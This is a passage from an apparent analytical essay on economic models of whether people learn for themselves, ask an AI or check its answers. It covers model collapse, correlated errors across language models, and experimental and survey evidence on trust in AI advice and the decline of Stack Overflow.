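As h rises, the loss from effort grows steadily. The loss from wrong answers shrinks, quickly at first and then more slowly. If we write x for u + (1 - u)h, the mean payoff becomes

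1 - (cx + u/x - u - uc) / (1 - u).

The only part that depends on the number of learners is cx + u/x, which is smallest when its two terms are equal. This happens when x is √(u/c), so the best share of learners is

h = (√(u/c) - u) / (1 - u),

and the mean payoff at that share is

(1 - √(uc))² / (1 - u).

In the running example, 38% of people should be learners, about three times as many as the 12% at equilibrium. The mean payoff would then be 0.81 instead of 0.70, and the AI would be right 88% of the time instead of 70%.

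Model-written text also raises the best share of learners. For any s, the best x is √(u(1 - s(1 - u))/c), and the best share of learners is (x - u) / ((1 - u)(1 - s)). With s at 0.3, this gives 44% learners and a mean payoff of 0.79, compared with 18% and 0.70 at equilibrium. With s at 0.8, the best share is 79%, but the mean payoff is only 0.71, because so much of the training text is copied that the AI adds little even with the best number of learners.

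The loss is much smaller when the cost of learning differs from person to person. In Le's example with costs from 0 to 0.6, raising the share of learners from 32% to 46% would maximize the mean payoff, but would increase it only from 0.84 to 0.86. The people who find learning easiest are already doing it, so additional learners would need to make a greater effort. The gap in the running example is therefore large partly because everybody has the same cost.

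What is best for individuals can differ from what is best for the group even when the environment doesn't change. Wakano and Miura (2014), in *Trade-off between learning and exploitation*, modelled individuals who learn while young and then divide the rest of their lives between learning more and using what they know. When copying is efficient, the population does best if everyone copies first and then spends half the remaining time improving on what they copied. But anyone who spends less time on improvements and more on using existing knowledge does better than the rest, because improvements mostly benefit later generations. As more individuals do this, the inherited knowledge shrinks until it is no longer worth copying and everyone learns alone. In one case in the paper, average fitness falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

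In the same model, the conflict disappears if learning takes no time away from using knowledge. Wakano and Miura suggest that learning on the job may therefore help sustain human culture. In Le's terms, people who find things out during their ordinary work have a low c, and they will keep doing so even when the AI is fairly accurate.

### Slow change leaves the largest gap

The gap between the equilibrium share and the best share depends heavily on how fast the subject changes. In the table below, c is fixed at 0.3 and people are assumed to write all the training text. In every row, the AI's accuracy at equilibrium is 70% and the mean payoff is 0.70.

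| Rate of change, u | Learners at equilibrium | Best share of learners | AI accuracy at the best share | Mean payoff at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 17% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 12% | 38% | 88% | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 77% | 76% | 0.71 |

People stop learning most completely in slow-changing subjects, even though a modest number of learners would keep the AI very accurate there. When u is 0.01, the equilibrium has about a seventh of the learners it should have. When u is 0.2, it has three quarters of them, and the population loses almost nothing from the shortfall.

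When change is slow, the equilibrium share of learners is close to u(1 - c)/c, so it falls in proportion to u. The best share is close to √(u/c), so it falls only with the square root of u. The square root arises because, with few learners, the askers' errors are roughly u/h and the learners' effort is ch, and their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at h² = u/c. If u falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the equilibrium share drops to about a quarter of its earlier value, from 10% to a little over 2%, while the best share halves, from 34% to 17%.

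### Paying learners for what others gain

A subsidy could close the gap by lowering the individual's cost of learning. At the best share of learners, the AI's accuracy is 1 - √(uc). People will keep learning at that point if it costs them no more than √(uc), so the subsidy has to cover the remaining c - √(uc).

In the running example, the subsidy would pay each learner 0.18, lowering the private cost of finding out from 0.30 to 0.12. The 0.18 equals the total gain to the askers from one more learner at that point. Paying it to 38% of people would require a tax of about 0.07 per person. Everyone would have a payoff of 0.88 before the tax and 0.81 after it, compared with 0.70 without the subsidy. If models write 30% of the text, the private cost has to fall only to about 0.145, because the AI is less accurate at the best share of learners and asking it is therefore a less attractive alternative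 to learning.

The subsidy covers a fraction 1 - √(u/c) of the cost of finding out, which is 82% when u is 0.01, 59% when it is 0.05 and 18% when it is 0.2. A slow-changing subject therefore needs few learners, but each needs a subsidy close to the full cost, much like a small paid staff that keeps a reference work up to date. A fast-changing subject would need a great many learners, each with a small subsidy.

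It would be hard to limit the subsidy to people who find out for themselves. Someone who asked the AI could claim to have found the answer independently and collect the money, and his text would look like fresh evidence in the next model's training data. It would be better to make finding out easier, for instance by opening public records or publishing measurements in a form that people can inspect. If this lowered c from 0.30 to 0.12, the mean payoff at equilibrium would be 0.88, minus whatever the improvement cost, and no tax would be needed to fund a subsidy.

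### Models in which people end up worse off

In Le's model, the mean payoff returns to its old level because a learner does equally well whatever others do. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) consider people who work in pairs, such as two students writing a report. Each can do the work, use AI or do nothing, and both benefit equally from whatever either produces. The AI gets worse as more people use it.

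In one example, doing the work yourself takes effort worth 2 and benefits both partners by 2.25 each. Using AI takes effort worth 1.5, but the benefit to each partner falls from 2.25 towards 1.25 as use spreads to everyone. Without AI, everyone does the work and has a payoff of 2.5. With AI, half the people use it and everyone's payoff drops to 2.25. People who still do the work themselves also lose, because some of their partners now use AI and produce work that benefits them less.

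Baumann and colleagues prove that, in their model, AI always lowers the average payoff if people would have done the task without it and some still do it themselves at equilibrium. Their result differs from Le's because an asker's mistakes in Le's model harm only the asker. That assumption fits someone choosing a restaurant, but a doctor's or an accountant's mistakes harm other people. In such work, an equilibrium that looks neutral in Le's model probably involves a loss.

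But the theorem assumes that everyone has the same costs, and Le's example with unequal costs shows how much this assumption can matter. Baumann and colleagues also find that AI raises the average payoff for tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as routine transcription. Le's model leaves out the equivalent case of questions that people would never have investigated themselves. For these, even a mediocre answer may be better than none.

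*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a more drastic possibility, that learning stops altogether. People in its model need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The effort to learn produces both. But each person adds so little to general knowledge that people choose their effort only for the specific knowledge it brings them. An AI that supplies specific advice therefore reduces effort, and the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge in this model, so the smaller stock makes the remaining effort less rewarding too.

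Le's learners are never in this position, because they can always get 1 - c by going back to learning, however little everyone else knows. This assumption is reasonable for questions anybody can check directly, such as whether a shop is open, but less reasonable for medicine, where a doctor who stops trusting the AI cannot rediscover the subject from one patient.

Whether knowledge collapses depends on how strongly people cut their effort when it becomes less rewarding. Let ε be the percentage by which effort falls when the return to it falls by 1%. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is very small, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X², while people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is greater than 4, people's effort falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks, so a small stock dwindles to nothing. A society that starts with plenty of knowledge can still avoid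 this, but only if the AI's advice is not too accurate. If ε is below 4, this collapse does not happen, but more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge.

An ε above 4 means effort responds very strongly, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that requirements such as years of medical training make it less responsive. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* adds that curiosity and professional norms may also keep people learning, and objects that summaries of the collapse result often omit the condition on effort. I would treat the collapse as a warning about fields where each generation needs the previous one's knowledge to learn anything at all, not as a forecast for knowledge in general.

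Acemoglu and colleagues show that deliberately making an AI's advice less precise can protect general knowledge and raise long-run welfare. In Le's model with equal costs, the same change would lead more people to learn for themselves, but askers would still be right 70% of the time and the mean payoff would still be 0.70.

### Why no single percentage fits every subject

Even within Le's model, the required share of learners varies widely. The table shows how much it varies with u, and c, the cost of finding out, matters just as much. If u is 0.05 and c is 0.1, as it might be for a programmer who can test a command by running it, the equilibrium has 47% learners and an AI that is right 90% of the time. If u stays the same and c is 0.6, perhaps for the long-term effects of a diet, only 4% of people are learners and the AI is right 40% of the time. The best shares of learners in these two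 cases are 69% and 25%. An average over all subjects would therefore be a poor guide to any one of them.

The figures are also higher for subjects that have far more model-written text than others, or many rare facts that are easily lost in copying. An AI that follows the majority will need more fresh text to correct an outdated statement if thousands of old pages repeat it.

Subjects also differ in how soon a shortage of learners becomes noticeable. If everybody in the running example stopped learning at once, as in Section 2, copied answers would remain the better choice until the seventh period. In a faster-changing subject, with u at 0.2, they would remain better only until the second period, and in a slower-changing one, with u at 0.01, until the thirty-sixth. A slow-changing subject can therefore seem healthy long after most of its learners have gone. Le so predicts that AI answers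 will deteriorate first in fast-changing subjects as copied text accumulates. Once people have adjusted, though, the model gives the same accuracy for all subjects with the same cost of finding out.

All these calculations assume that people decide separately for each subject whether to learn or ask. Baumann and colleagues examine what happens if habits carry over between tasks. In their extreme case, people must use the same approach for routine tasks, where AI helps, and for demanding ones, where heavy use of it does harm. The more time people spend on routine tasks, the more of them use AI for everything, and the greater the loss on demanding tasks. Someone used to asking AI about train times may ask about drug doses in the same way, although the answers differ in how fast they change, how hard they are to find out and who suffers if they are wrong.

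## When checking an AI answer is worth its cost

The people in Section 6 either learned for themselves or asked the AI. Le also considers people who check the AI's answers, as Enquist's critical social learners check what they copy, and works out whether these checkers can survive among people who don't check.

### Askers and checkers

A checker pays c_v to test each answer, and c as well if the answer turns out to be wrong, which happens with probability 1 - a. The three payoffs are:

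- learner: 1 - c
- asker: a
- checker: 1 - c_v - (1 - a)c

A checker does better than an asker if

(1 - a)(1 - c) > c_v.

The left side is the chance that the AI is wrong, multiplied by what the checker gains from replacing a wrong answer, which is a right answer minus the effort of finding it. The two payoffs are equal when the AI's accuracy is

a = 1 - c_v/(1 - c).

In the running example, a check that costs 0.05 gives an accuracy of 0.93.

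A checker does better than a learner if ac > c_v, because the checker saves c whenever the AI is right. Without checkers, accuracy settles at 1 - c, so checkers can spread from there if c_v is below c(1 - c). In the running example, this is the limit of 0.21 from Section 3. Checkers write down right answers, which makes the next AI more accurate. The higher accuracy helps askers and checkers but not learners, who eventually disappear.

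Askers and checkers then coexist in a stable mix. If more people check, the AI makes fewer mistakes, so checking becomes less worthwhile and some people stop. If fewer check, mistakes become more common and checking becomes worthwhile again. Everyone has a payoff of 0.93, compared with 0.70 when nobody checks. This result is Le's Proposition 2.

Le doesn't calculate how many people check, but the formula for the fresh share in Section 6 gives the answer, because checkers' text is as good as learners'. The share of people who check is

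u(1 - c - c_v) / ((1 - u)(1 - s)c_v).

In the running example, 68% of people check the AI's answers if people write all the training text, and 98% check if earlier models write 30% of it. Once models write more than about 32% of the text, everyone checks and the AI is still less than 93% accurate.

The next table shows how the cost of a check changes the outcome when u is 0.05, c is 0.3 and people write all the text.

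| Cost of a check, c_v | Share who check at equilibrium | AI accuracy | Mean payoff | Best share of checkers | Mean payoff at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% | 95% | 0.97 | 100% | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 68% | 93% | 0.93 | 99% | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 32% | 86% | 0.86 | 69% | 0.89 |
| 0.15 | 19% | 79% | 0.79 | 55% | 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 13% | 71% | 0.71 | 47% | 0.84 |

When a check costs 0.05, universal checking would raise the mean payoff only from 0.929 to 0.935. The gap between the equilibrium and the best outcome is 0.11 without checkers, so a check at this cost removes nearly all of it. A check that costs 0.15 or 0.20 leaves the gap about as large as it is without checkers.

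More of the gap also remains in subjects that change slowly. If u is 0.01 and a check costs 0.05, only 13% of people check, although 44% would be best. At 13%, one more person who checked would neither gain nor lose by it, but everyone else together would eventually gain 0.46 per period, about nine times the cost of the check.

### Checks that miss mistakes

These results assume that a check always reveals a wrong answer. Suppose instead that it catches one with probability d. The checker's payoff becomes

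a + (1 - a)d(1 - c) - c_v,

and checking pays only while the AI's accuracy is below

1 - c_v/(d(1 - c)).

If d is 0.5, the limit falls from 0.93 to 0.86, as it would if the check cost twice as much. About 63% of people still check, nearly as many as before, but the AI makes twice as many errors. Even if everyone used this check, the AI would be right only 90% of the time.

False alarms also make checking less useful, because people then work out for themselves something the AI already had right. If a check catches every mistake but also rejects one right answer in ten, it stops being worthwhile once the AI's accuracy reaches 89%.

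People can also choose how carefully to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who hand tasks to an AI. More thorough checking takes more effort, and a worker who detects an error redoes the task. An easy, careless check can then displace a better one. Suppose people in the running example can test an answer fully for 0.05, or skim it for 0.01 and catch 30% of mistakes. About 58% would skim and 42% would test fully. The AI's accuracy would drop from 93% to 92%, and everyone would be very slightly worse off than if nobody could skim.

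Checking an AI becomes less valuable as the AI becomes more accurate. Before subtracting its cost, a perfect check is worth 0.21 when the AI is 70% accurate, 0.05 when it is 93% accurate and 0.007 when it is 99% accurate. Nobody in the running example would check a 99% accurate AI at a cost of 0.05. But in the model, the AI cannot stay that accurate once people stop checking.

When errors do more harm, checking remains worthwhile at higher levels of AI accuracy. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives a similar rule for readers of scientific papers. They should trust a paper without checking once its chance of being correct exceeds 1 - c_v/D, where c_v is the cost of checking and D is the damage from using a wrong result. In Le's model, 1 - c takes the place of D, because a wrong answer is worthless but does no further harm. If a wrong drug dose did additional harm equal to the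 value of ten right answers, a check with a cost of 0.05 would be worthwhile until the AI was 99.5% accurate.

Kuhle also shows how checking can become harder to justify as AI makes papers easier to write. Readers have a fixed amount of attention, so checking one paper means passing up more of the others. They respond by ignoring unknown authors, trusting famous ones and checking only those in between. As writing becomes almost effortless, the share of papers that anyone checks approaches zero.

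Something like this already happens. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which referees assessed the same paper with different authors listed. When the paper listed only its Nobel laureate author, 23% of referees recommended rejection, compared with 65% when it listed only the junior co-author.

### What makes a check independent

How many mistakes a check catches depends largely on whether it could go wrong for the same reason as the AI. A programmer can run a command, a cook can weigh the flour, and a tenant can read the law instead of a summary. These checks can also fail, if the scale is broken or the tenant misreads a clause, but for reasons unrelated to the AI's mistake.

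A second AI model is a much weaker check if it learned from the same text. In the running example, all the AI's errors come from facts that have changed. Another model of the same age, trained on the same pages, would give the same outdated price or repealed law, even if a different company had built it. Comparing the two answers would therefore miss the errors that matter in Rogers's model. Someone who checks this way also adds nothing new to the next model's training text.

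Le recommends tools that make it easier for users to check an answer against a source. The benefit could be large, since reducing the cost of a check from 0.05 to 0.035 in the running example would make everyone check. But the source must come from someone who found out the answer firsthand. If an AI wrote the linked page, the user is only checking the answer against another copy.

Summaries of many sources have the same weakness. Kuhle considers a question with two possible answers and a large number of papers on it. Careful authors are right with probability q, independently of one another, while the rest adopt one AI's answer. If the AI is wrong, right answers remain in the majority only if the share of papers that adopt its answer is below

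1 - 1/(2q).

If careful authors are right 80% of the time, the majority view is wrong once more than 37.5% of all authors copy the same mistake. An AI that summarizes the majority view then repeats that mistake, and reading more papers of the same kind doesn't help.

An AI that also referees papers can make this worse by rejecting those that contradict it. If it accepts only half of them, the limit falls to about 17% of authors using AI. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, its mistake prevails even when no author has used AI. A summary of papers that have not been reviewed avoids this filter, but it still fails when more than 37.5% of authors use AI.

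### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

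Newer models show the same tendency. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that picked the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's mistakes did not help predict another's.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and the formula for the effective number of votes is

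9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

Adding more models of this kind could not raise the number above about 2.6. On average, the models answered about 32% of items wrong. If their errors were independent, a second model would be right on 68% of the items the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.39, it would be right on only about 41%.

All nine models were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, which would be almost impossible if their errors were independent. If these were answers in the running example, a proper check costing 0.05 would still be worthwhile after all nine models had agreed, because it would save 0.091 × 0.7, or about 0.064. Someone who assumed that the errors were independent would see no reason to check.

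Kohli estimates that a panel of people has about twice as many effective votes as a panel of models. But the comparison favours people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake shared by most people would count as correct. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, but even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the models' effective number of votes rose only to 2.7.

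A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model had the right answer to 98% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

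A second model can still be useful if it differs enough from the first. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models check their own and one another's solutions. Checking helped least when a model reviewed its own work and most when the checker came from another model family, especially in mathematics and logic. A checker can find an error in a proof without any new facts, but it can't tell from an outdated address alone that the person has moved.

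Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose more independent models. They measured how much two models' writing had in common by compressing their texts together, since shared patterns take up less space. On ten separate sets of test questions, the least similar pairs had about half as many shared errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. The least similar pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce, so choosing models carefully reduces the problem without removing it.

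Comparing models can't catch a mistake they all make. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between models can be a useful signal, but it also describes a chemistry problem where all four models gave the energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. Someone who reread the question or checked the units in the answer key could have found the mistake in seconds.

### Checks that serve many people

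Suppose 100 people in the running example need the same fact. About 68 of them check the AI's answer, and their combined effort is worth 3.4 right answers. If one person checked and published the result, the effort would be worth 0.05 right answers, plus another 0.3 if the AI was wrong. The other 99 could then use the result with almost no effort.

Sharing can also justify checks that no individual would make alone. When the AI is 99% accurate, one person gains 0.007 from a check that costs 0.05. But a group of six could expect to gain about 0.057 from one shared check, which is more than the check costs.

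*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that an author structures a research paper's argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning. A small reduction in that work therefore benefits each of them. Authors could provide working code, the original measurements, or the exact passage that supports a claim. This would lower c_v for everyone without requiring them to trust somebody else's check.

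Publishing the results of checks on AI answers makes the checks more valuable, but it also gives each person a reason to wait for someone else to do the checking. Kuhle compares this to a 1980 argument by the economists Grossman and Stiglitz. If an AI summed up all research perfectly, nobody would have a reason to produce any, so independent work needs a reward that people can't get by copying the AI.

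A hospital or trade association could pay for checks that its own members need, since even a small group may recover the cost. A public office is probably better suited to pay for checks of facts that many unconnected people use, such as food prices or changes in the law. AI developers could spread the cost furthest because they have the most users. But if they published their checks, competitors could train on them for free, and users would have to trust a company's checks of its own product.

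People who rely on a published check are copying again. If u is 0.05, the result has a 40% chance of being out of date after ten periods. Any mistake in it also reaches everyone who uses it. A useful record would therefore give the date and method of the check, and someone would need to repeat the check from time to time, preferably by a different method.

### Answers nobody can check soon

Checking an AI answer can be too expensive to be worthwhile, even when it is technically possible. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) attributes this to slow feedback and a shortage of experts.

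Under Le's condition, checkers survive only if the effort of checking, c_v, is less than c(1 - c), where c is the effort of finding the answer independently and both are fractions of a right answer's value. This limit is at most 0.25. If c is 0.9, the limit is only 0.09, because detecting a mistake is worth little when replacing it takes so much effort. If checking takes more effort than that, the population returns to the equilibrium without checkers, where the AI would be right only 10% of the time.

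Someone who rejects an answer doesn't always need to find a better one. Kuhle's readers don't use a paper that fails their check, and so avoid the damage it would have done. If an AI recommends an irreversible investment, a reason to doubt the advice may be valuable even to someone who cannot name a better one.

Long-range forecasts are an example of delayed feedback. An engineer can't wait thirty years to see whether a bridge lasts before deciding how to build it, but can check the traffic counts and corrosion rates behind the forecast, and how accurate earlier forecasts by the same method were. That record is useful only if the future resembles the period it covers, and a model that predicts next month's traffic well may do badly over decades.

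Asking several models is a poor substitute for checking an answer independently. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This figure exaggerates how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

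Other results from the same study are more convincing. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Comparing their forecasts with the outcomes revealed this bias, which comparing the models with each other would not have done. The Metaculus community's combined forecasts were also more accurate, with about half the average squared error of the best model, even though the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

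Advice about values is even harder to check, because there may be no outcome that shows whether it was right. Agreement between models is especially weak evidence here. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, had about five times as much agreement beyond chance as two human readers. If people reasonably differ on a question, such close agreement may only mean that the models have similar tastes.

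Somebody deciding whether to move a parent into a care home can still check the factual parts of an AI's advice, such as the fees, the waiting time and the quality of care. They can visit the home, ask the parent, and ask people who chose each option what they later regretted. These checks bring in experience that the AI's answer may have left out, though they don't prove which choice is right.

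## Whether people check AI answers and still publish what they find out

In the running example, 68% of people check the AI's answers when a check costs 0.05, and 12% find things out on their own when nobody checks. These predictions assume that people know how accurate the AI is and do whatever benefits them most. Researchers have begun to study how real people respond to wrong AI advice, how often they open a source, and what they still post in public. No study measures the share of checkers, the share of learners h, or the share of model-written training text s as the models define them, but some of the evidence gives good reason to doubt the predictions.

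### Following an AI that is wrong

*Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a January 2026 preprint by Shaw and Nave, describes three experiments on cognitive surrender, which means accepting an AI's answer without thinking it through. About 1,300 people attempted seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

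Most participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those who could use it opened it for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, and they were more confident than those working alone.

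Following the chatbot was less foolish than this suggests. Across the puzzles it answered correctly and those it got wrong, people who had it solved about 51%, slightly more than people without it. In Le's terms, an asker did at least as well as a learner, with less effort. A checker would have done much better than either, since it takes a few seconds to see that a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together.

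People rejected 20% of the wrong answers they saw. This could mean that one person in five checked perfectly or that everyone checked and caught one mistake in five, so we can't infer from it how many people checked. If each checker catches only one mistake in five, the formula in Section 7 implies that a check costing 0.05 is worthwhile only while the AI is less than 64% accurate. The AI in the running example settles at 70% accuracy even if nobody checks, so nobody would start checking.

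In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 238 of the 450 people 20 cents for each right answer and a chance in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A check that caught 42% of mistakes at a cost of 0.05 would be worthwhile as long as the AI was less than 83% accurate.

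Le's model predicts that pay will affect whether people check, because c and c_v are fractions of the value of a right answer. Someone who gains nothing from a right answer has no reason to spend even a few seconds on addition. *Is That Clear?* (2026) also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when verifying it is more worthwhile. But Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

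### Whether people notice that an AI is unreliable

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied the feedback separately. Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth it disagreed with the student, and the table shows how often the student switched to its answer.

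| Feedback and last question | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, student unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| No feedback, student unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Feedback, student sure and right | 67% | not tried | 21% |
| No feedback, student sure and right | 38% | not tried | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from a third experiment, which assigned feedback at random. Its last question was one the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so every switch was a mistake. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

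Without feedback, students relied as much on an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as on one that had always been right. Their trust was high from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to build gradually, and it fell only when students saw that the adviser had been wrong.

The equilibrium in Section 6 depends on people noticing when the AI's accuracy drops below 1 - c and going back to finding things out themselves. If only 5% of people in the running example kept learning and the rest noticed nothing, the AI would end up right 49% of the time. Askers would keep using it, although each could get a payoff of 0.70 by learning. Rogers's snerdwumps didn't have to notice anything, because those with stale answers left fewer offspring, but people who choose for themselves have no such safeguard unless mistakes come to light.

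People discover some mistakes quickly, such as a wrong closing time for a shop. Jones and colleagues mention financial, dietary and career advice as cases where the evidence may come too late or have too many possible causes.

The experiments probably understate how well people can check AI answers, because Jones and colleagues told students not to consult outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. Both studies therefore rule out the best kind of independent check and measure how well people can judge an answer by thinking about it. Real assistants also aren't usually told to argue for a wrong answer.

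What people already know gives them some protection against wrong advice. When students without feedback felt confident about a question and disagreed with the adviser in their first conversation, it persuaded them 88% of the time if it was right and 54% if it was wrong. On questions they were unsure about, wrong arguments worked as well as right ones.

General warnings seem less useful. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which people were taught to be wary of AI as a source. They trusted AI less in general, but its false statements still influenced their reasoning. Links to sources are more promising. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), the links made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, while explanations made people more likely to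 accept both.

### What people do and what they say they do

Outside experiments, people rarely open such links. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, and 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. According to Pew figures quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, people clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't.

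The 1% also doesn't measure how many people check answers. Many searches are for things that hardly matter, and people can test an answer without clicking, for example by going to the shop. Some people who click only want more to read, and the page they open may itself be a copy. The gap between 8% and 15% may also be partly because summaries appear for questions that are easier to answer briefly.

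*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced something finished, such as a document or a program. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations, but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning. Anthropic suggests that polished work may seem to need no checking, but also that people may test it outside the conversation, for instance by running the code.

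These records can miss people who check answers outside the chat. They can also count people who only ask Claude to justify its answer, which isn't an independent check because the justification comes from the same source. The sample includes only conversations with several exchanges, so it excludes the people who most resemble Le's askers, those who take the first answer and leave.

Surveys cover more people but depend on what those people remember and are willing to admit. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. KPMG (2025), the accounting firm that worked with them, reports that 66% rely on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. National figures differ widely. University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) report that 78% of workers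 in China had relied on unevaluated output, compared with 51% in their summary for New Zealand.

The 66% figure doesn't separate people who skipped a check once from those who never check, and the other 34% aren't necessarily checkers. Le's share is about answers as much as people. A worker who checks nine answers in ten belongs to the 66%, but does almost as much checking as someone who checks them all.

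People may also want to check but be unable to. In a small pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86% of participants felt able to verify an AI's answer to a simple problem, but only 59% felt able to for a complex one. These figures are again self-reported, and they measure whether people felt able to verify an answer, not whether they did. But they fit the idea that c_v rises with difficulty and that people therefore check least where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

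### People who distrust AI, and work that checks itself

Some people rely on AI too little. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chatbot once or never. In the third, people who used it that rarely solved 48% of the puzzles that the chatbot would have answered correctly, compared with 77% for those who used it more often (both figures are for people without pay or feedback). Since the chatbot was wrong half the time, avoiding it lowered their overall accuracy by only about 7 percentage points. Current models would solve nearly all such puzzles, so the same habit would lower accuracy more outside the laboratory.

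A person who refuses to ask an AI and investigates instead is a learner in Le's model. The running example settles with fewer learners than would be best, so a moderate amount of excessive distrust of AI would raise the mean payoff.

This works only if distrust makes people investigate. UNLEASH (2025) reports that trust in AI fell from 63% to 56% between the 2022 and 2025 editions of the Melbourne and KPMG survey, while the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. Yet two thirds of people in the later edition said they relied on AI output without evaluating it. Many people apparently doubt AI in general but still accept individual answers without checking them.

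Checking is hard to avoid in some kinds of work. A programmer who pastes in an AI's code usually runs it, and code that fails produces an error message or a wrong result. In the running example, everyone checks when checking takes very little effort, so programming may well have a high share of checkers. But running a program won't necessarily reveal a security hole or an outdated method that still works.

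Le's checkers write down what they find, but a programmer who runs the code, finds the mistake and fixes it has no need to tell anyone. If the programmer keeps the correction private, nobody else benefits from it.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers used to publish many such corrections on Stack Overflow. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimated that ChatGPT reduced posting there by about 16% in the six months after its release. The estimate comes from comparing Stack Overflow with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and with two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was a poorer substitute. Readers' votes on posts stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the missing posts were no worse than those that remained.

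The decline has since become much larger. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied over two million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, new questions were about 80% below the earlier trend.

Han and colleagues also used a language model to sort 54,600 questions about Python, the forum's most popular language, by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, about 33% were basic, 53% intermediate and 15% advanced. Three years later, about 7% were basic, 35% intermediate and 54% advanced.

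Advanced questions appear to have become less common even though their share rose, because the total shrank so much. If Python questions fell by the same 80% as the average, then for every 100 questions that the old trend would have produced, there would be about 1 basic question instead of 33, 7 intermediate ones instead of 53, and 11 advanced ones instead of 15. This rough calculation, which combines a figure for 30 languages with shares for Python alone, implies that the forum lost nearly all its basic questions and about a quarter of its advanced ones.

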